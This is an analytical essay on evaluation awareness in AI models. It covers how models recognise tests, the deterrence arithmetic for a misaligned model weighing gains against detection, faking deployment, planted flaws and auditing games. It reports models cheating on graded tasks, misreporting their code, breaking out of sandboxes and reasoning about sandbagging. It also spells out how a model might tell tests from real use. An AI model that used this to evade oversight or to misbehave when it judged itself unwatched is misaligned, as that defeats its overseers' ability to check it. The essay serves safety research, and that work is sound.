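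With access to a model's internals, an examiner can use a probe to help estimate the harm rate in deployment. Suppose the probe detects an active trigger 90% of the time and correctly reports its absence 95% of the time. By Srivastava's formula, about 55,000 deployment cases and as many test cases are enough to estimate the harm rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. However, the formula requires samples from deployment and a probe of known accuracy. An examiner may have neither before release, so the result is more directly useful for monitoring a model in use.

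Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour that has no trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After m clean trials, the probability of at least one failure in n later uses is

n / (m + n + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 uses and 99% over a million. The starting assumption is harsh because it gives no special weight to the possibility that the model never misbehaves. But the calculation shows why, if real uses far outnumber tests, even perfectly realistic tests give little protection against a failure that must not happen even once.

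### People as stand-ins for the model

Some safety researchers suggest avoiding the measurement problem by replacing the untrusted model with people. A *red team* of trusted experts, helped by AI tools, works in copies of the tests and in a pretend deployment, and the experts try to work out which one they are in. Unlike a pretend deployment for the model, this one can give its users real powers, such as internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. If the experts can't tell the two apart, a model of roughly expert ability probably couldn't either.

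The inference holds only if the team is at least as good at the task as the model. The researchers divide the task into exploring an environment for evidence and drawing conclusions from that evidence. They expect skilled people to compete with an expert-level model at exploration, but models may be better at drawing conclusions from text, since they can pick up patterns that people miss. The team can compensate by training a copy of the model to classify transcripts of the model's sessions, with the correct answers supplied. The researchers think a model at this level is unlikely to be able to resist such training.

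The researchers acknowledge a gap here, because the trained classifier sees a session only after the people have finished exploring. A model might notice a subtle pattern early and use it to decide where to look next, which neither the people nor the classifier can do.

The team also has to try the classifier on kinds of tests it has not seen. Otherwise, the classifier may only learn which subjects the builders happened to choose.

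Red teams are expensive, so the researchers suggest starting with cheaper methods that can expose obviously unrealistic tests.

| Method | Strength of the evidence | Danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the opening prompts | Weak | None | Low |
| Collect sessions from a model already in use | Stronger | Slight | Fairly low |
| Use a human red team | An upper limit, if the comparison holds | Low | High |
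| Deploy the untrusted model | A direct measurement | Highest | Fairly low |

The team's situation differs from the model's, but many of the differences only make the result more cautious. For example, people notice how long they wait for a reply, whereas a model may not. If the team recognises a test from its timing, its result overestimates the model's ability to recognise tests. A clue that exists in real deployment but not in the pretend one would be a more serious problem, because the team could then fail where the model would succeed.

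Deployment awareness also limits what a red team can prove. Suppose the team works in 300 randomly chosen deployment environments and is never sure that one is real. That result is statistically consistent with a recognition rate of up to about 1% per environment. At a 1% rate, a billion real uses would include about 10 million recognisable cases, and even a rate of one in 100 million would leave about ten.

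The researchers want to establish that some moderately capable models are trustworthy enough to monitor stronger ones. Without such monitors, a person might have to review every action a stronger model takes. The researchers don't claim that the method can rule out a dangerous model, but a rough upper limit on a model's awareness would be valuable for choosing monitors, even if it did not apply to much more capable models.

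### The cost of a convincing test

A model may also be able to recognise deployment without finding a specific proof. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, a companion essay by Kovařík and Tomáš, argues that a strategic model could estimate how much its situation would cost to fake. If faking it would cost more than any examiner would plausibly spend, the situation is probably real.

The essay is about whether tests before release would catch a misaligned model that is at least as competent as a skilled human expert, plans ahead, and knows broadly how its developers test and use it. It assumes such a model without claiming that such models are likely.

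A question about what a model would do with great power takes a minute to write, so a real offer of power in that form would look like a test. But an AI company that uses a model to develop its next system may give it a large body of research data, messages and experimental results. To fake this, an outsider would have to invent all of it without contradictions, and the model may only need to find a few to recognize the test. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 1,000 facts form 499,500.

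Kovařík and Tomáš conjecture that the highest-stakes situations tend to take too many resources to fake, because important work requires a lot of real information. Proving this would need a precise measure of a task's complexity and a rule for how the resources needed for testing grow with it, and neither exists yet. AI may make simulations easier to build, though a more capable tested model would examine them more closely.

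In a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that a builder could create the environment only as the model explores it, and rewind the test whenever the model notices a contradiction. Kovařík replied that this would become laborious in a complicated situation. Some contradictions would involve events from much earlier in the test, so the builder would have to redo long stretches of it. At other times, the model would become suspicious for reasons the builder couldn't identify. Eventually, it might take less work to build large parts of the environment in full.

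Developers could make deployment easier to fake by giving the model less information. They would have to do this in deployment as well as in tests, or the extra information would reveal deployment. If they can fake only low-resolution video, the deployed model would need a low-resolution camera too. Having less information makes the model less useful, and the loss is greatest for the work that most needs testing.

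Kovařík and Tomáš reject the idea of adding deliberate errors to deployment so that errors no longer suggest a test. Developers can copy only the flaws they know about, and they can't safely corrupt information that the work depends on.

They see more promise in asking the model to cooperate. Developers could tell it not to examine its surroundings more than the task requires, and to report when it becomes sure whether it is in a test, then treat any violation as a warning sign. But an honest model might learn that its situation is real by doing its job, which would make the warning hard to interpret.

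The most favoured countermeasure is to test models on work that the examiner really does. An AI company can test whether a model would sabotage its research far more easily than an outsider can, because the company already has real data and a real setting. Similarly, a researcher who writes grant proposals can test whether a model sabotages its advice on one.

Even these tests have to be disconnected from their consequences. By the time the researcher runs the test, the real proposal has probably gone to the funder, and the builder has to remove every sign of that from the model's surroundings. This is manageable for a single proposal, but for a model that runs a large part of a company's research, removing the signs could be as hard as inventing the situation from scratch.

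## How much uncertainty a test needs to create

A model can suspect that it is in a test without being able to tell tests from real use. Take the rare conversation described earlier, in which a user shares a working password for a cloud server and then leaves until morning. Suppose one in 100,000 of the inputs a model receives is a natural conversation of this kind, and one in a million is a perfect copy that a test builder has inserted. Ten million inputs then contain about 100 natural cases and ten tests, so the probability that any such conversation is a test is 10/(10 + 100), or 1/11.

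This is an application of Bayes' rule. Let t and n be the frequencies of tests and natural cases of some kind, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the test generator and deployment produce a particular transcript x of that kind. The probability q that x comes from a test is

q = t × P(x) / (t × P(x) + n × Q(x))

For perfect copies, P(x) equals Q(x), so q is t/(t + n) for every transcript. If q starts at 9%, running 100 times as many tests raises it to 91%, in natural cases as well as in tests. The model can't tell the two apart, so it has to misbehave equally often in both.

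The table compares these two builders with a third, half of whose tests contain an obvious flaw that never occurs in real use.

| Tests | Average q in tests | Average q in natural cases | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copies, one in a million inputs | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Perfect copies, one in 10,000 inputs | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Half flawed, one in a million inputs | 52% | 5% | 0.5 |

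The second builder's tests arouse the most suspicion, but they predict behaviour in real use better than the third builder's. A high rate of stated suspicion therefore doesn't discredit a test unless the rate is lower in comparable natural cases. Igor Ivanov, who builds such tests, agrees. He wants models to be unable to tell tests from other cases, and accepts suspicion during deployment as a by-product.

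That by-product can still do harm. The robot-controlling model in *SayDo* poured because it thought the test required it, and a model that mistook a real kitchen for a simulation might do the same.

### How many tests deter a calculating model

Suspicion can also be useful. Suppose a model gains G if it misbehaves undetected in a real case, and loses L if it misbehaves in a test, perhaps because its developer then retrains it. If it behaves well, it gains and loses nothing. A model that weighs these outcomes misbehaves only when

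(1 − q)G > qL

which is the same as q < G/(G + L). If L = 10G, the break-even point is q = 1/11. The model in the password example is exactly at this point, so slightly more frequent tests would deter it.

Substituting the formula for q gives the condition that a builder has to meet for each transcript x:

(t/n) × (P(x)/Q(x)) > G/L

With perfect copies and L = 10G, the builder needs more than one test for every ten natural cases. If the model would gain 1,000 times as much as it could lose, the builder needs more than 1,000 tests per natural case. That may still be practical when the situation is rare. If it arises naturally in one input in 10 million, the tests would make up about one input in 10,000.

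The copies don't have to be perfect either. With L = 10G and ten tests per natural case, the condition holds even for a transcript that is nearly 100 times as likely in deployment as in tests. A judge might spot such tests easily, but the model would still have too much to lose. If a natural case contains a conclusive sign of deployment, however, P(x) is zero and no number of tests is enough.

Monitoring real use reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose overseers catch 5% of misbehaviour in real cases, and the model then loses L, as it would if caught in a test. Its chance of getting caught is q + 0.05(1 − q), which reaches 1/11 when q is about 4.3%. One test per 22 natural cases is then enough, instead of one per ten.

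Tests before release can't deter a model for long. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 of the password tests and then releases the model to users who hold a billion conversations a day. About 10,000 natural cases occur on the first day, ten times the number of tests. A model that knows roughly how much real use it will get can account for this from the start. To maintain the deterrent, the developer would have to keep inserting more than 1,000 tests a day.

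### Delegating a task to an AI that cannot tell when it counts

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use game theory to analyse a similar problem. A principal wants an AI to perform a task, but the AI may have a conflicting objective. The principal can't restrict the AI's options or punish it, but can simulate the task and hide from the AI whether the task is real or part of a test, which is what *imperfect recall* means here.

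A simplified example shows how this can work without any punishment. A developer announces that it will run n tests followed by one real task, and that it will cancel the real task if the AI misbehaves in any test. The AI can't tell the occasions apart or remember earlier ones, so it can only choose a probability p of misbehaving each time. It does harm if it passes every test and then misbehaves in the real task, which happens with probability

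p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of harm is highest when p = 1/(n + 1), where p is the probability that the AI misbehaves on any one occasion and n is the number of tests. With ten tests, an AI that wants to do as much harm as possible misbehaves one time in 11. It fails at least one test about 61% of the time and does harm about 3.5% of the time. With 100 tests, the chance of harm falls to about 0.37%.

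The tests *screen* the AI, because an AI that misbehaves often will probably fail before it reaches the real task. They also *discipline* it, because it has to behave well most of the time to reach the real task. Chen and colleagues find that a principal who commits to a testing plan can screen or discipline arbitrarily well by adding tests.

Commitment means that the principal carries out the announced plan. A developer in a hurry might prefer to announce 100 tests and run five, and an AI that expects this has less reason to behave. Chen and colleagues find that screening still works without commitment, and also when the AI sees information that partly reveals whether the task is real. But without commitment, testing helps only if recall is imperfect, because an AI that knows it is in a test can simply pass it.

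A language model that starts each conversation afresh already has imperfect recall, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks doesn't unless the developer also controls the notes. The AI also needs a reasonable idea of how often tests occur. Current models may overestimate this, which is the useful direction to err in. In the 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, all the models answered "test" more often than the mix of transcripts justified. This shows that the models were too suspicious, but not that their suspicion deters them from anything.

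### What a deterred model leaves hidden

The main objection to relying on deterrence is that a deterred model and a harmless one give the same test results. The results may correctly predict that both will behave well in deployment, but they don't show what either would do if it were sure nobody was testing it.

The break-even point changes when the model's circumstances change. A model with L = 10G behaves well as long as q is above 1/11. Suppose it then reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow whatever it does, so that L falls to a tenth of G. The break-even point rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and the model misbehaves in cases where it used to behave well. The earlier tests gave no warning of this because they all measured the model's behaviour while L was still 10G.

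To find out whether such a model would misbehave if it weren't deterred, an examiner needs q to be *below* the break-even point, so the same tests can't easily also deter it. One way to lower q is to run very few tests. If perfect copies of the password conversation make up only one input in 10 million, q is 1/101, and a model with L = 10G would misbehave in the tests too. But about 100 natural cases occur for each test, so the model would probably do real harm many times before a test caught it.

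The examiner could instead reduce the model's suspicion directly by *steering* it, or altering its activations while it runs. Transformer reported that when Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell sharply and misaligned behaviour rose in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition of tests explained only part of its good results.

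Steering may leave much of the suspicion in place. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card on a test that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone. The developer used an activation oracle, a tool that describes what a model's activations represent, to estimate how often the model was aware of being tested without saying so. Steering reduced this rate substantially, but it remained fairly high. A steered model that behaves well might therefore still be doing so because it suspects a test.

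### Models that follow another rule

The deterrence rule describes a model that has stable aims, estimates q and acts on the estimate. Few results show current models doing all three, and some show models responding to tests quite differently.

One of them misbehaves more when it expects a test. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment. A higher q makes this model more likely to misbehave, so the builder's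 extra tests would backfire.

Anthropic suspects that when Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, its ethical principles become more prominent in its processing. This explanation doesn't involve gains and losses either. If it is right, the model has no hidden plan, but the test still overstates how well the model behaves when nothing reminds it of those principles.

Some evidence suggests that incentives affect what models reason about. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave a set of questions to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of training. In one condition, they told the models that scoring above a threshold would block their deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first condition, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose.

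More reasoning of this kind didn't always change behaviour. In another of their environments, the model submits private answers to a survey about possible upgrades and then has to give a copy to a safety board. The model reasoned more and more about who might check the two sets of answers, but its rate of misaligned actions had no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that a model could recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it would earn credit for following harmful instructions.

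Their interpretation of the model's reasoning is open to dispute. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show models reasoning about how they will be graded.

When a model's reasoning about oversight and its bad behaviour both disappear, the cause can be hard to identify. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% at deployment. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

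### The guessed purpose of a test

In the most direct comparison between tests and real use, Hsu and Arnesen gave six OpenAI models long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in similar situations in anonymised Codex records, which is the opposite of what safety researchers usually fear. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

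The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they suspected a test. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads), it succeeded in only 22.8%. Plausibly, a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

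These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. An unusually worded warning, for example, might both suggest an injection and be easy to misread. To test this, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it.

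The study has only six models. Its test cases only approximately match the real cases, so some of the gap may come from harder test cases. That would not explain the effect of changing the stated purpose, since the cases stayed the same. OpenAI also notes that models that scored better in the test tended to do better in production, so a developer could still use the test to compare models even though it gave the wrong rate for each one.

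*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar effect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. To check whether these thoughts caused the difference, the researchers took runs in which the model had not mentioned a test and inserted such thoughts at the start of its reasoning. Ten of the 11 inserted thoughts moved compliance in the expected direction.

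This complicates the use of steering. If an intervention removes half of all thoughts about tests, but only the half that concern ability, the total rate of evaluation awareness would fall sharply, while the model's caution about safety tests might not change.

The deterrence rule also assumes that the model knows what the examiner will penalise. A model may correctly put q at 99% and still fail a test because it has misjudged which behaviour would incur the penalty L. The examiner might then conclude that the model is reckless, when it was trying to do what it thought the test required.

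### A model that stops cheating when told of a test

An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows the more familiar pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a coding environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

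| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when told of the test as when not told, whereas Fable 5.2 nearly stopped. This result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes nothing. The models were different, and the line added here also hinted at the test's purpose. A model told that a benchmark measures its *behaviour* can infer that cheating will count against it.

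The 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it suspects nothing. Suppose it recognised the honeypot without help in half of the ordinary runs and cheated in 7% of those. For the average to be 34%, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half. The experiment doesn't show how often the model recognised the honeypot, so the real figure could be 34% or higher.

peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days. Cost limited it to one change to the prompt, chosen because it had looked the most telling in an earlier study. The line was also far more explicit than anything a model would normally see. The author first titled the post "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid" but later became less sure that this was true, and refers readers to a comment by Tim Hua.

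A paranoid model suspects a test everywhere and may behave well in both tests and real use, while a situationally aware model suspects a test mainly when there is one. The honeypot experiment can't distinguish the two because it has no natural cases for comparison.

Another of peralice's results somewhat supports the second description. On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It did much of the work outside the part of the program that the benchmark timed, and tailored its solution to the test data. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

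Some of the cheating was also hard to see. The model claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences materially changed what the code did. From these claims, peralice at first thought the model was honest and the automatic grader was wrong.

This experiment and Hsu and Arnesen's study suggest that recognizing a test can shift a model's results in either direction, depending on the model and on what it infers the test rewards. In Kissane and colleagues' coding tests, greater realism made no significant difference to cheating. An examiner therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in real use.

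### How Anthropic weighs tests against other evidence

Anthropic addresses this problem in its Risk Reports, where it argues that its models pose an acceptable level of risk. In the second, published in August 2026, it raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic says this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment, and that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It is making the tests more realistic, partly by starting them from real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests,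 such as those based on monitoring during deployment.

The contents list of an Anthropic risk assessment shows where tests fit into its argument. The first claim is about what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second rests on the alignment assessment itself. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. Evaluation awareness bears on this third claim, as does the model's ability to commit sabotage and to hide messages in its reasoning.

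A calculation shows why several lines of evidence help. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A harmless model always passes the tests, and a dangerous one passes 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises nine tests in ten. After the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. If overseers then monitor its work, with a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model, and find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%.

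The second step assumes that a dangerous model that passes the tests is no better than others at evading the monitors. Anthropic doubts this too. According to Kumari, it warns that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe, which would also make researchers less confident that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. If a dangerous model that passes the tests would also evade the monitors 90% of the time, then finding nothing in monitoring lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from about 6.3% to 5.7%.

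A single alarming result needs similar care. When an audit produces a transcript of bad behaviour, Anthropic asks whether a situation like it could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. For its main case studies, it chose transcripts in which the model didn't say it was being evaluated, but it acknowledges that this precaution is far from enough.

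With each new model, Anthropic updates its argument by stating which claims have changed. For Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards), greater capability weakened some supporting claims, but Anthropic said its conclusions had more support than they needed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi broadly agrees but worries that this procedure could let the company keep repeating an argument after it has stopped being credible, if each change is small enough to dismiss.

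Mythos 5.2 is a hard case for this kind of weighing. Anthropic placed it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment), and it could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research.

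Better recognition of tests might explain some of the improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that uses interpretability tools to look for cases where a model internally treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, but its awareness score was close to that of Mythos 5.1, which broke out far more often. Awareness as measured here therefore doesn't readily explain the whole drop in breakouts, although the audits and the sandbox scenarios are different tests.

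cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but giving almost no estimate of how recognition changes its behaviour, in either direction or size. Readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, a property that cheema calls *evaluation invariance*.

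An examiner can combine invariance with indistinguishability in a single limit. If a model's chance of misbehaving in any one case of some kind always lies between a and b, then

difference between tests and real use ≤ (b − a) × TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the tests and the natural cases of that kind. If suspicion can move a model's cheating rate only between 7% and 34%, and the distance is 0.2, the rate in tests is within 5.4 percentage points of the rate in real use. Halving either the effect of suspicion or the distance halves the possible error. A developer could estimate the effect of suspicion by changing what it tells the model about the test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, although a model might react less to a stated test than to one it had discovered for itself.

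## Planted flaws for scoring AI alignment researchers

An AI system that does alignment research has to get the research right as well as behave well. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Convincing results can therefore contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work.

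Planted flaws help with scoring because the examiner already knows the answer. Suppose an examiner trains a model to favour Russia's interests slightly in policy discussions, then gives it to the AI researcher being tested and asks what is wrong with it. The AI passes if it reports the bias or, in a repair task, returns a model without it.

### A flaw to find and an origin to hide

The researcher has to be able to find the flaw but should not be able to tell that somebody planted it. If it can tell, its score may not predict how it would do on real models.

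A researcher that recognises a planted flaw knows that the examiner already has the answer, and may work differently than it would on a real model. A dishonest researcher would report the planted flaw, because hiding it would lower its score, but could still hide a flaw in a real model that nobody else had noticed. An honest researcher might stop after finding one flaw because it expects only one to be planted, whereas a real model could have several.

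Models already suspect tests in this kind of work, as they did in the sabotage scenarios of Souly, Kirk and colleagues.

The other problem is that the researcher may find the flaw through traces of the planting. Suppose planting leaves an obvious trace in 60% of models, and the researcher finds every flaw in those models but only 20% of the flaws in the rest. It will find 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%, of the planted flaws. If natural flaws have no such traces, it will find only 20% of those.

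These traces are harder to remove than the flaws in a simulated conversation. A researcher may be able to read the planted model's weights, record its activations, retrain it and compare it with the original, so the examiner has much more to disguise.

### Traces in a model's activations

Examiners usually plant a flaw by *fine-tuning* a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even when it reads unrelated text. Their method has four steps:

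1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.
2. For each of the first five tokens, calculate the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer.
3. Translate this difference into words by inserting it into a prompt and looking at which words the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

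One of the models had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send prompts to both versions of each model. A second AI graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details, such as the false baking advice the model had learned.

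| Information given to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent could usually identify the subject before asking the model anything, but it recovered the details much less often. A researcher can therefore use the traces more reliably to find where to look than to work out the whole flaw.

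A strong trace of one subject in unrelated text is also evidence that somebody trained the model narrowly, because broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Withholding the original model from the agent may not help the examiner much. In a smaller experiment, the agent did about as well when it compared the flawed model with an ancestor from before the chat training.

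Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

An examiner might hide the trace by mixing other data into the training set. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents about false facts and found that adding only 4,000 passages of ordinary web text weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 added passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so hiding the trace this way may also weaken the planted flaw. The researchers also caution that other traces may remain.

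*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) advises against arbitrarily mixing chat data into the training data for model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. In one collection of small models trained on sample conversations, adding chat data made ordinary answers worse and made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's.

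They recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on answers to copy. They also suggest moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

With q = 0.7, the model keeps 70% of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. Lowering q makes the model more like the original but weakens the planted behaviour, so the examiner has to find a value that preserves enough of both the resemblance and the behaviour.

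Careless planting can make a flaw easier or harder to find. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as words, on 19 models with planted flaws. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage from planting may therefore lower a researcher's score, while traces left by planting may raise it, and an examiner who sees only the score can't tell how large either effect is.

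### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams discovered the objective.

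People can't replay such a game once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead and offers 56 planted models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made as follows:

1. Choose one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.
2. Train a copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show the behaviour. One method uses 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other, which Marks and colleagues inspired, uses 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model showed it.
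3. Collect prompts that make a model with this behaviour confess to it.
4. Train the planted model on rewritten answers that leave out the confession. A stronger version of this training also penalises the original confessions.

Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions gives 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

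The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which has the flawed model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

The training method had a large effect on how often the investigator succeeded, even though the behaviours were the same. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of planted model best represents future frontier models, and recommend testing on many kinds.

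At least one kind of success depended on a trace left by planting the flaw. The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by chatting with the model, but did much better with a tool that makes the model write the *user's* next message. The model's training data was full of users who said they worked at Anthropic, so it invented similar users, and the investigator then checked how it treated users from other companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that picked up the same favouritism from ordinary training might not invent such users.

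AuditBench hides what the flaw is, but its instructions tell the investigator to look for a planted behaviour. It therefore measures how well an investigator searches, but can't show whether the same investigator would search as hard, or report as honestly, if it believed the model was real. The investigator also never has to decide whether a model has a flaw. It gets no credit for finding a fault that Llama had before the planting, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

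### Planted and real software bugs

Software security researchers have used planted bugs for years and can compare them with real ones. They often use them to evaluate *fuzzers*, programs that run other software on huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of computing time. Most of the programs they tested came from a bug-finding competition.

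Across the 16 competition targets, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%. They found none of the 50 real bugs that public records listed for the same software. An examiner who assumed that real bugs were as easy to find as planted ones would have expected them to find about 42.

All 50 real bugs were in three programs. In one planted version of each of those programs, the fuzzers found 155 of 204 planted bugs, or 76%, which suggests that the difference didn't come from the programs being unusually difficult.

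Bundt and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the bugs' locations. The usual planting tool runs a program on a sample input, records which parts of the code run, and puts bugs there. Fuzzers reach those parts easily, but real bugs tend to lie further from the main path. Newer versions of the tool produce bugs that are harder to find, but still significantly easier than real ones. Some planted bugs also contain obviously machine-made variable names, so bug-finding tools can become good at recognising the planting method.

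Part of the difference may come from selection. The real bugs left in a popular program have survived years of use and testing, so most of the easily found ones are already gone. The same would apply to alignment flaws that remain in a model after its developer has checked it.

Trying to make planted bugs harder to find risks making some of them impossible to trigger. For one target, the examiners used a method that places bugs at the edge of the code that earlier runs had reached, and the fuzzers found one of 97. The method doesn't supply an input that triggers each bug, so the low score could reflect weak fuzzers or bugs that no input can trigger.

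A second comparison is with AI systems that find bugs in code. According to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), these systems often reach an accuracy above 90% on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their reports are correct when they scan real software. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between planted and real bugs.

The two percentages measure different things, and the rarity of real bugs alone could explain a large drop. Suppose a detector flags 90% of faulty code and 10% of sound code. If half of the examples are faulty, 90% of its reports are correct. If one example in 100 is faulty, only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, are correct. An AI researcher who has only searched models with planted flaws could raise as many false alarms about real models. Examiners can measure these false alarms by including models without a planted flaw and not saying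 which they are.

### Flaws that no efficient observer can find

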